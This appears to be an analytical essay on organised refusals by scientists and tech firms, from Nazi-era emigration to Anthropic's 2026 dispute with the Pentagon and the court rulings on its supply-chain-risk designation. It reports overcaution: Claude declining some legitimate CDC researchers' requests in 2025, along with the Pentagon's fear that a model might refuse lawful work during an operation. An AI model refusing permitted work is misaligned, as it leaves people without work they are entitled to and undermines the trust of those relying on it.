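The Nazis dismissed Jewish scientists and political opponents from German universities, and many of them went abroad. Most of the scientists who left Germany after 1933 were not refusing to work for Hitler; the government itself had caused the loss. In 1957 Heisenberg listed this loss among the reasons Germany had been so much worse placed than the United States to build a bomb. He also blamed old, badly funded laboratories and pressure on gifted young people to enter other professions. American universities, meanwhile, had new equipment for nuclear physics and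 had taken in many of the emigrants.

It is hard to say how much the exodus held Germany back. Walker finds that until the end of 1941 German researchers kept almost exactly level with those in Britain and America on the first task, showing that a reactor could produce energy and material for weapons, so the remaining physicists were evidently good enough for that work. The army then declined to pay for the next stage, and having more physicists might not have changed that decision.

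The emigrants probably made a larger difference where they went than in the country they left. Szilard, Bethe, Teller and Franck all worked on the American bomb, so their departure gave another government the skills that the first one lost.

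## What have organised refusals achieved in democracies?

Scientists and engineers in a democracy can refuse together and in public, so withholding should work better there than in a dictatorship. Nuclear scientists in West Germany tried withholding their work in 1957, as did American academics in 1985, Apple in 2016 and Google's employees in 2018. Each time the government still got most of what it wanted, usually from somebody else. The refusals had more effect on public debate and on what particular companies would build.

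| Case | Who refused | What they refused | What the state did next | Main reason for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Göttingen declaration, 1957 | 18 nuclear scientists | Any part in making, testing or using nuclear weapons | Parliament voted for modern weapons in 1958 | West Germany had already renounced making a bomb and could rely on American warheads |
| Star Wars pledge, 1985–86 | About 6,500 academics | Money from the US missile defence programme | Went on funding the research | Enough other researchers were willing |
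| Project Maven, 2018 | 3,000 to 4,000 Google employees | Google's analysis of drone footage for the Pentagon | Used another company | The protest made Google leave, but Palantir took over the work |
| Apple and the FBI, 2016 | One company | Writing software to help unlock an iPhone | Got into the phone with outside help and dropped the case | The FBI found a substitute |
| Apple and the UK, since 2025 | One company | Building a way into encrypted backups | Replaced a worldwide demand with one for British users | American pressure narrowed the demand; the legal case is still open |

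### The Göttingen declaration

On 12 April 1957, eighteen of West Germany's leading nuclear scientists declared that none of them would take part in making, testing or using nuclear weapons. Konrad Adenauer, the chancellor, and Franz Josef Strauss, his defence minister, wanted the new West German army to have tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. The scientists thought a small country like theirs would be safer if it gave up nuclear weapons of every kind. They were willing to keep working on nuclear power.

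Six of the eighteen had been prisoners at Farm Hall, including Heisenberg, Weizsäcker and Otto Hahn, a co-discoverer of fission. Heisenberg refused openly and in writing in 1957, whatever he had done under Hitler.

However, the scientists were refusing to do work that Adenauer's government had already renounced and did not need. In October 1954, in the agreements that let West Germany rearm and join NATO, Adenauer had promised not to manufacture nuclear weapons on West German territory. He planned to rely on American warheads, guarded by American soldiers, and to equip German forces with the aircraft and missiles to deliver them.

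On 25 March 1958 the Bundestag, the West German parliament, voted to equip the armed forces with the most modern weapons, including ones that could carry nuclear warheads. Adenauer's conservatives had won an absolute majority the previous September, so the declaration had evidently not turned most voters against him either.

West Germany never built a bomb, but it had already promised not to in 1954, before the declaration, and its allies had strong reasons to hold it to that promise. No later government tried to break it. If one had, the scientists' refusal might have mattered, because that government would have had to find other physicists. The declaration had a clearer effect on public debate. A week earlier, Adenauer had described tactical nuclear weapons as little more than a development of artillery. That claim was harder to maintain once the country's best-known physicists had contradicted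 him. In 1959 several of the signers helped found the Federation of German Scientists, which continued to campaign on the responsibilities of science.

### The Star Wars pledge

In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to research ways of shooting down nuclear missiles. Critics called it Star Wars. Two years later the programme's officials began recruiting university scientists and quickly received about 3,000 inquiries. Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois responded by pledging "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", as quoted by the American Physical Society (APS).

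Physics Today reported that by May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, including majorities in 59 physics departments. John Kogut, an Illinois physicist and one of the organisers, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* that 57 per cent of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments had joined. *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’*, a newspaper report, said that 42 of Princeton's 56 physics faculty and senior researchers had signed.

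Unlike the Göttingen scientists, these academics were turning down money that the government was offering. One of the Princeton organisers expected the refusal to hurt some researchers. But physicists who would never have applied for SDI money gave up nothing by signing, and the totals do not distinguish them from those who made a sacrifice.

Kogut, in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*, argues that SDI would make nuclear war more likely and offer only imaginary protection. In the pledge to refuse SDI funding, he and the other organisers argued that researchers who took the money would lend their universities' names to the programme just when it needed prestige to win votes in Congress. They were withholding their reputations as much as their labour, and were not relying on a shortage of physicists to stop the programme. That was probably sensible, because much of the work went to weapons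 laboratories and defence contractors, whose staff had not signed.

The pledge does not seem to have left SDI short of scientists. Lisbeth Gronlund, a Cornell graduate student who helped run the campaign, conceded to the Los Angeles Times that plenty of people were still willing to work on it. James Ionson, a chief scientist in the programme, dismissed the signers as not germane. He had reason to play down the boycott, but the inquiries of 1985 suggest he had enough applicants. Congress increased the programme's budget from about $1.4 billion for 1985 to more than $3 billion for 1987, though each year it approved less than Reagan had requested. Scientists' doubts may have contributed to the cuts, but so did the budget deficit and concern about a treaty with the Soviet Union that limited missile defences.

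The campaign did bring other scientists into the debate. Members of the American Mathematical Society later voted on whether to support SDI, and 57 per cent of those voting on the first resolution refused to lend the programme "a spurious scientific legitimacy". Shulman reports in *Math Society Votes Down Funding by SDI, Military* that about 7,000 members voted, nearly twice the usual turnout in elections for the society's officers.

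Some opponents of SDI also disliked the boycott. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Ruina shared the signers' concern about the programme's goals but urged extreme caution about restraining university research and pressuring colleagues. The worry about pressure is reasonable, because the pressure that makes a boycott effective can also make it less voluntary. In a department where most professors have signed, a graduate student may need their approval to get a job.

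SDI never produced the shield Reagan had described. The technical problems were formidable and still unsolved when the Soviet Union collapsed. The Clinton administration renamed the programme in 1993 and gave it more modest aims.

### Google and Project Maven

In March 2018 the public learned that Google was helping with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse footage from military drones. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) reports that 3,000 employees signed an open letter against the work in April. Later accounts give about 4,000, and Clubic's *Google face à une fronde interne sur l’usage militaire de son IA* (2026) ("Google faces an internal revolt over the military use of its AI") adds that twelve people resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published AI principles that ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance. In October it dropped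 out of the bidding for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud computing contract.

The employees' protest is by far the best explanation for Google's withdrawal from Maven, since the company had shown no sign of leaving beforehand. But the Pentagon did not have to give up the project, because Palantir, a data analysis company keen on military work, took over the contract.

In February 2025 Google removed its promise about weapons from its principles, less than seven years after making it. Demis Hassabis, who heads the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, co-wrote a post that cited global competition for leadership in AI. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). But Google had made the promise voluntarily, so it could also drop it voluntarily. That December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform for its staff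 that runs on Google's Gemini models. By March 2026 Google was supplying AI agents for unclassified work to a Pentagon workforce of about three million.

On 27 April 2026 more than 600 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice-presidents, asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified work. They argued that the company could not detect or stop harmful uses on classified networks, according to Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’* (2026). Google signed the agreement for the classified work the same day.

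The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that the Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". The contract states that the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no right to veto the government's lawful operational decisions, and Google agreed to adjust its safety filters on request. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, thinks the wording on intended uses has no legal force. A Google spokesperson said the company remained committed to the consensus against both uses.

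Collins (2026) reports in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* that a Google director resigned in June. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that the research engineer Sofia Liguori, who had signed the April letter, resigned in October over the company's military contracts. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) cites a BBC report that other staff had left or were preparing to. There is no sign that any of this has changed the contract.

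In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes trying to stop the deal from inside the company. He lobbied Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who signed a court brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. By Turner's account, senior managers insisted that Google would not give in, and the company then signed the deal quietly. Turner lost the argument, and the managers would no doubt describe it differently, but his account suggests that even support from very senior staff was not enough.

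### How much power do AI workers have?

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, made the best early case that AI workers had leverage over their employers. He begins with a 2019 remark by Hassabis that AI researchers can "vote with their feet" and each have a lot of power because there are too few of them. In his account, a side has more bargaining power the more a breakdown in talks would hurt its opponent and the better it could bear its own losses.

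By that test, AI workers looked strong in 2020. Specialists with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year, and companies found them hard to replace. Google also relied on the public's goodwill, which made bad publicity damaging. In a small British survey, 16 per cent of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of all technology workers. However, few AI workers belonged to unions, and confidentiality agreements limited what they could say in public.

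Belfield also treats the dispute over military AI as a game between the government, the companies' managers and their employees. Companies had not yet worked widely on autonomous weapons, and he argues that they would do so only if all three agreed, which gave employees something like a veto. In April 2018, fifty researchers boycotted KAIST, a South Korean university, over a research centre it ran with an arms company. KAIST soon clarified that it would not work on autonomous weapons, which seemed to support Belfield's view that researchers could prevent such work. But KAIST may never have intended to do it, in which case the researchers obtained a reassurance that required the university to give up very little.

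The idea that employees have a veto looks weaker than it once did. Employees can stop a company only if its managers think overruling them would hurt the company more than giving way. Google's managers apparently thought so in 2018. By 2026 they also had to consider what they would lose to rivals who accepted, and what the Pentagon might do if they refused, since it had excluded Anthropic two months earlier. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) still relies on Belfield's account of the workers' shared culture and scarce skills, but neither stopped Google from signing.

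Because their skills are scarce, researchers can leave an employer more easily than they can change what it does. Someone who moves from Google to another leading laboratory may find that it also works for the Pentagon. And a company can lose a few researchers and still keep the model they helped to train.

The work has also changed. Maven was a particular project that the Pentagon needed a company to carry out, and engineers could refuse to work on it. In 2026 the Pentagon was buying access to Gemini, which Google was developing anyway for its ordinary customers. Almost everyone who had improved Gemini had contributed to the military product, but the contract depended on hardly any of them. To withhold their labour from the Pentagon, employees would have had to stop working on Google's main AI product, which is much more to ask of a colleague. Belfield had warned that workers might lose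 bargaining power if companies moved from research to implementation, because the companies would need fewer highly skilled people.

He was also unsure whether AI workers would stay united as their numbers grew. The fall from about 4,000 signatures to 600 suggests that they did not, particularly as Google's workforce had roughly doubled. But more than 900 Google employees had publicly backed Anthropic's limits earlier in 2026. A third of the April signers asked to stay anonymous for fear of reprisals, so some employees who did not sign may have shared the objections but feared reprisals too.

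Belfield claimed only that activism had temporarily paused the relationship between the US military and technology companies, and "perhaps lastingly complicated" it. The pause did prove temporary. In 2018, two anonymous Google employees were fighting a censored search engine for China straight after Maven. They called opposing one project after another "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". Staff have to win every such dispute, while managers can wait until fewer people object.

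### Apple and the FBI

In December 2015 Syed Farook and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and the police then killed them both. The FBI had Farook's iPhone but could not unlock it, and guessing the passcode was risky because the phone could erase its data after too many wrong attempts. In February 2016 a magistrate judge, Sheri Pym, ordered Apple to provide "reasonable technical assistance", which included disabling the erase function, according to DW's *Apple refuses court order* (2016).

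Apple's *Customer Letter* (2016) explained why the company refused to write the government a new version of the iPhone's operating system that lacked several important security features. The software did not exist, and Apple feared that in the wrong hands it could unlock any iPhone in someone's physical possession. Apple was therefore refusing to do the work of creating a new tool, even though the government's need was easy to sympathise with.

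No court decided whether the government could make Apple do the work. On 28 March, less than six weeks after the order, prosecutors told the court that the FBI had got into the phone and no longer required Apple's help. An FBI official later told Congress that the bureau had needed a third party to get in (DOJ Office of the Inspector General, *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements*, 2018).

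James Comey, the FBI's director, told Congress that the bureau had tried everything before going to court. Axios' *DOJ* (2018) reports that the inspector general found this "not borne out by the facts", although Comey had not lied. The inspector general also criticised communication within the division that handles the FBI's technical work. A government may thus overestimate the cost of a substitute (S in the bargaining model) because the officials negotiating with the builder don't know what their colleagues could obtain.

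The government still got into Farook's phone, but Apple avoided writing the software. That matters because a method for getting into one phone may not work on the next model, whereas Apple could have adapted its own software to new models. Apple also benefited from being in a country where it could challenge the order publicly. But because prosecutors withdrew, it won no ruling that would protect it against a similar order in future.

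### When the maker cannot comply

A company can protect its users by promising not to hand over their data, or by designing its product so that it has nothing useful to hand over. A company that relies on a promise can still hand the data over. A court can order it to, a new chief executive can change the policy, or an official can threaten its other business until it gives in. Google's promise about weapons was similar, because the company could have built them at any time.

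With Apple's Advanced Data Protection (ADP), an optional setting for its online storage service iCloud, the user's own devices generate and keep the keys that unscramble the stored data. Apple's servers hold only the scrambled version, so an official with a warrant gets data that neither he nor Apple can read. This design keeps the data unreadable however much Apple wants to cooperate or the government threatens it. Without ADP, Apple holds the keys to much of this data and can respond to a warrant with readable backups.

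Farook's phone was an intermediate case. Apple did not know the passcode, but it could write software that would let the FBI guess it safely. Even with ADP, Apple could regain the ability to help, because a company that supplies a device's software can usually change how the device behaves. A future update could, for instance, copy the keys to Apple. A government that wants the data must therefore make the company rebuild its product, which takes time and skilled work, can weaken security for many people besides the suspect, and is hard to hide. This makes compulsion more difficult and shifts the argument to whether a company may sell such a product at all.

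Google's classified contract has nearly the opposite design, because the Pentagon has the working tool and Google cannot intervene. Clubic explains that the network is physically isolated from the internet, so Google cannot see what officials ask its models or what they do with the answers.

### Apple and the UK

In January 2025 the British government served Apple with a technical capability notice, a secret order under the Investigatory Powers Act that requires a company to be able to give the authorities access to data. Court documents later showed that the order covered iCloud customers anywhere in the world, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*. In February Apple stopped offering new users in Britain Advanced Data Protection (ADP), its optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud. Apple said it had never built a back door or master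 key to any of its products and never would. It could not switch ADP off for existing users, so it would have to ask them to do so themselves if they wanted to keep their iCloud accounts.

Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, writes that Apple appears to have effectively complied by withdrawing ADP. Digitec's *iCloud backdoor* (2026) reports that Apple claims it never implemented the order. Both may be right, because Apple built no new way in but now holds the keys to the backups, photos and notes of British users without ADP. iMessages and some other kinds of data, such as health records, remain end-to-end encrypted.

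The Trump administration did more than Apple to narrow the demand. It objected to British access to American customers' data, and after months of negotiations Britain dropped the first notice. In September 2025 Britain issued another, limited to UK users, and American officials did not press it to withdraw that one, according to City AM's *UK orders Apple to give access to encrypted iCloud backups*. Apple's first legal challenge was dismissed, and it filed a new complaint in July 2026 (Henrys, 2026, *Apple launches new legal challenge*).

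On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases about surveillance, confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. The government had refused to confirm or deny this for almost two years. The ruling, *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026), also covers claims by the campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty. The tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful and plans to hear that question in the first half of 2027.

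The government argues that a judge can already authorise a search of a suspect's home or car, and that the same should apply online. Its spokesperson said the notice simply requires Apple to maintain its ability to help the police, as it has done for years. Apple argues, among other things, that the Act does not let ministers dictate which security features a company offers. If the tribunal rejects that argument, Apple could still design a product it cannot open, but might not be allowed to sell it in Britain.

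## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026?

Google's employees could not stop their company from signing the Pentagon's terms in April 2026. Anthropic's managers had refused a similar demand two months earlier. The Pentagon held to its terms, bought from other suppliers and designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. When one court struck down part of its case, the Pentagon relied on another law. Anthropic lost military business but kept its limits, and in November it went public at a value of almost $2 trillion.

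### What Anthropic supplied before the dispute

Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California, who heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, describes the company's relationship with the government in detail in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Defense Department also used Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic made for national security work, through partner companies' platforms. The Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

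Throughout this period, Anthropic's usage policy for the Department prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. By January 2026 the policy was otherwise looser than the one for ordinary customers, and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The Department had therefore accepted limits on its use of Anthropic's technology for about two years. Lin found no sign in the record that any official had raised a supply chain concern about Anthropic before late February 2026.

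For commercial customers, Anthropic backed up its usage policy by training Claude to decline certain requests and by running separate software that could detect and sometimes block harmful ones. On Claude Gov, the monitoring software could only record risk scores, which Anthropic could not see. Lin found that the usage policy for military work was purely contractual. Anthropic could not read the Department's prompts, so it might never have found out if an official had broken the policy.

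### From a negotiation to an ultimatum

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow every lawful use. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Starting in December, Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

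On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Department contract for AI services. This probably made it harder for Michael to compromise, because exempting Anthropic would now have meant making an exception to a rule that covered all suppliers.

Amodei kept the private talks polite. In a 15 January email, he wrote that his proposals came from knowing how the models behave and where they fail, not from second-guessing how the military runs its operations. He also offered several times to help the Department switch suppliers if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

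Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said that none of the Department's many other vendors had raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Department and its contractors, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

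Amodei called these threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. They do contradict each other as descriptions of Claude, but they make more sense as bargaining. Hegseth was telling Anthropic that he could accept either of two of the alternatives in the bargaining model, using a substitute or compelling Anthropic to comply.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February and gave a different kind of reason for each limit. He opposed mass domestic surveillance on principle, as incompatible with democratic values, and argued that it was legal only where the law had not caught up with AI. He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved, mostly on practical grounds. He thought they might prove critical to national defence, but that current AI was too unreliable to run them. The Department had not accepted his offer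 to work with it on improving reliability. Better technology might therefore end his refusal on weapons, but not on surveillance.

The Department held that the law and elected leaders limit what the military may do, and that a supplier's terms of service should not add to those limits. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Department has also said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose. If that is true, accepting the limits would have done little to restrict its use of Claude in practice, and the Department was refusing to give up the authority to decide.

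### The ban and the designation

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He gave the Defense Department and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and said that no company doing business with the US military could do any commercial business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer customers' emails. In the same post, he said that Anthropic would keep serving the Department for up to six months.

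Civilian agencies obeyed within hours or days. The Treasury, the State Department, the government's personnel office and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission all ended or blocked the use of Claude, though most of their work has little to do with fighting wars.

The formal justification came after the announcement. On 2 March, the next working day, Michael wrote a four-page memorandum explaining why Anthropic was a risk. Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice of it on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." Lin found this hard to reconcile with Michael's memorandum, which described Anthropic as hostile and the threat as unacceptable. At the least, Michael was still willing to buy Claude on the right terms after assessing Anthropic as a risk.

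### Why the Department called the limits a security risk

Soldiers can plan around a tool with known gaps more easily than around one that might stop working during an operation. Michael argued that Claude was the second kind, because Anthropic could disable the model or change its behaviour during combat if it thought the military had crossed one of the company's limits.

Thayer (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, makes a milder version of the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but thinks a supplier creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of something the military depends on. He also filed the only outside brief listed on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit case *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Anthropic's supporters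 included former military leaders, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google.

The Department's best evidence that Claude might refuse lawful work came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), where Claude declined some researchers' requests in 2025. But the CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The episode shows that training a model for public use can interfere with legitimate government work. It is much weaker evidence about Claude Gov, which, according to Anthropic, had received only positive feedback from its users.

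The Department also relied on a conversation in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a secret operation abroad. Press reports that Anthropic put into the court record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the exchange raised concerns that Anthropic might disable its software.

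Accounts differ on whether this was an objection. According to Steptoe, the appeals court relied on evidence that Anthropic had said an operation would violate its terms. Lin found that the record did not show whether the executive was worried about ethics, the law or Claude's ability to do the task. Michael identified no attempt to stop the operation, and before the ban Amodei told the Department that Anthropic did not object to the operation. Even so, a commander might reasonably be alarmed to learn that a supplier was asking about a secret mission.

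Michael's claim that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operations has a firmer basis than it first seems. He later said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may well have meant this as flexibility, but an officer who needed an exception during an operation would have to reach someone at the company and get their agreement.

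The technical part of Michael's case was weaker. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Department has installed it. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic must train a new version, which the Department and its cloud providers test before approving. The government then dropped the claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation, and argued instead that the company might secretly alter a future version. As Lin pointed out, many other software suppliers could do the same. By then, the government's reason for singling out Anthropic was that it did not trust the company.

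### How much did Anthropic refuse?

Anthropic and the Pentagon still disagree about how much the company refused. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael telling CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management applications and weapons development. He asked who was in the Department's supply chain "besides weapons developers". A ban on weapons development would be far wider than the two limits Amodei described.

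But *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), a report by the conservative outlet RedState on the September ruling, lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic permitted, along with foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Michael may have been thinking of the Department's contractors, since Anthropic's policy was stricter for ordinary commercial customers than for the Department. He may also have meant older terms, because the company had loosened its restrictions over time. In either case, the undisputed facts in Lin's ruling show that by February the negotiators still disagreed about only two uses.

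### Why the two courts disagreed

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so on 9 March the company challenged him in two courts. In Lin's court in San Francisco, it challenged the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a defence procurement law, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors. It challenged the other designation, made under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. That law is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and companies challenge exclusions under it directly in the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

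The courts disagreed from the start. On 26 March Lin suspended all the measures before her, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the Department gets AI during a war (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*).

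| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
| Does the law require a bad motive? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
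| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Struck down the designation and blocked the wider bans | Upheld the exclusion from the Department's supply chain |

Lin thought § 3252 was about hidden sabotage by people hostile to the United States, not a company openly insisting on a contract term, and she saw no reason to suspect that such a company would turn to sabotage. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. Congress had told him to explain which less drastic measures he had considered, but he did not. The Department's rules required a risk assessment by its intelligence under secretary, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to stop contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

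Lin accepted some of Anthropic's arguments but rejected its claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers. She also left the Department free to stop buying Claude, so even a complete victory in court would not have won Anthropic the contract terms it wanted.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They read "manipulate" in § 4713 as covering any deliberate change to how a product works. Anthropic trains Claude to decline certain tasks, so in their view it manipulates Claude. Katsas wrote that the court had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but that the definition does not depend on them. The majority also accepted that the Department might reasonably fear a refusal during an operation.

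Anthropic told the court that it had no kill switch. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Department cannot keep using old versions indefinitely. This argument is better than Michael's original one, because a model trained to refuse will do so without anyone at Anthropic intervening. But the refusals at the CDC came from the commercial model, and Lin had found that the two limits existed only on paper. The majority relied on what Anthropic could do in training, with little evidence that it had built these limits into the military version.

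In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and covers only deceptive acts. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being officially designated a national security threat. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The majority's reading is broad and could cover every major AI company, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. A secretary must still show a significant risk to national security, but the courts are likely to defer to him on that.

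The two readings of the law are compatible because the statutes are worded differently, and the D.C. Circuit said it did not dispute Lin's reading of § 3252. The judges' conclusions about motive are harder to reconcile. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it in public. She noted that officials had accepted the limits for two years and had raised the supply chain threat only after newspapers reported the dispute. Trump and Hegseth acted the day after Amodei's statement, and attacked the company's rhetoric and ideology. The D.C. Circuit, however, found that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, and would not have objected to its views on AI policy.

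The ultimatum supports the D.C. Circuit's view. Hegseth threatened the designation on 24 February, two days before Amodei's statement, and said Anthropic could avoid it by accepting the term. But Anthropic's refusal of that term does not explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude, or why Hegseth tried to cut the company off from contractors' unrelated business. The two courts were also judging partly different acts. The government may have excluded Anthropic from military systems mainly because of the contract dispute and imposed the wider bans mainly as punishment.

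### The request for a rehearing

Anthropic's victory in August did not lift the Department's exclusion, because the § 4713 designation was still in force. Michael said so publicly a week later, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026).

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic argues the panel gave Secretary Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice Congress required. The panel had treated any failure to give notice as harmless because Anthropic later got a chance to respond and failed to change his mind.

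On 18 November, the government opposed the request for a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November.

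It is also unclear how broadly the designation applies in practice. According to the law firm post *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, government lawyers said in Lin's court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Department. Steptoe noted in October that the Department had still not posted the formal order it needs to apply the § 4713 exclusion broadly.

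### Did the Department need Claude?

Hegseth was right that he had other vendors. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. In a memo to staff that later leaked, Amodei called the "safety layer" OpenAI had reportedly agreed to "safety theater", though as a competitor he was not a neutral judge. Google signed in April without a veto, and by May the Pentagon had eight suppliers for its classified systems. In the bargaining model, S was low enough for the Department to turn Anthropic down.

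However, the Department could not replace Claude immediately, so for a time it depended on a product it officially considered a danger. Trump and Hegseth both allowed six months for the change, and the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the war with Iran even after talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited by Freedom Bunker.

Anthropic did not try to use the difficulty of replacing it at short notice as leverage. Amodei had promised a smooth transition and said that the models would remain available on the terms he had proposed for as long as the Department needed them. The company could not have switched off the installed models anyway, and Trump had threatened it with prosecution if it was unhelpful. Threatening to stop supplying Claude during a war would also have proved the Department's point about unreliable suppliers, so this kind of leverage is of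 little use to a company that wants to be trusted with military work.

The government was also interested in Mythos, Anthropic's cybersecurity model. On 7 April the company announced that it would use Mythos to find and fix weaknesses in important software. Ten days later Amodei discussed working together on the model with senior White House officials, and press reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it. In May, Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" that officials were handling across the government. Lin treated this as evidence that the government did not really regard Anthropic as a saboteur. It also suggests that Anthropic had something the government could not easily get elsewhere. But the company gave national security customers substantial free help with Mythos, and Lin mentions no attempt to trade access for the two limits.

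### What the refusal cost and changed

Anthropic told the court that if all the measures stood, it would lose 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026, but Lin suspended most of them after a month. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the designation had already cost it billions in lost business. The losses Lin describes in detail are smaller. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a rival model for work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about being associated with it.

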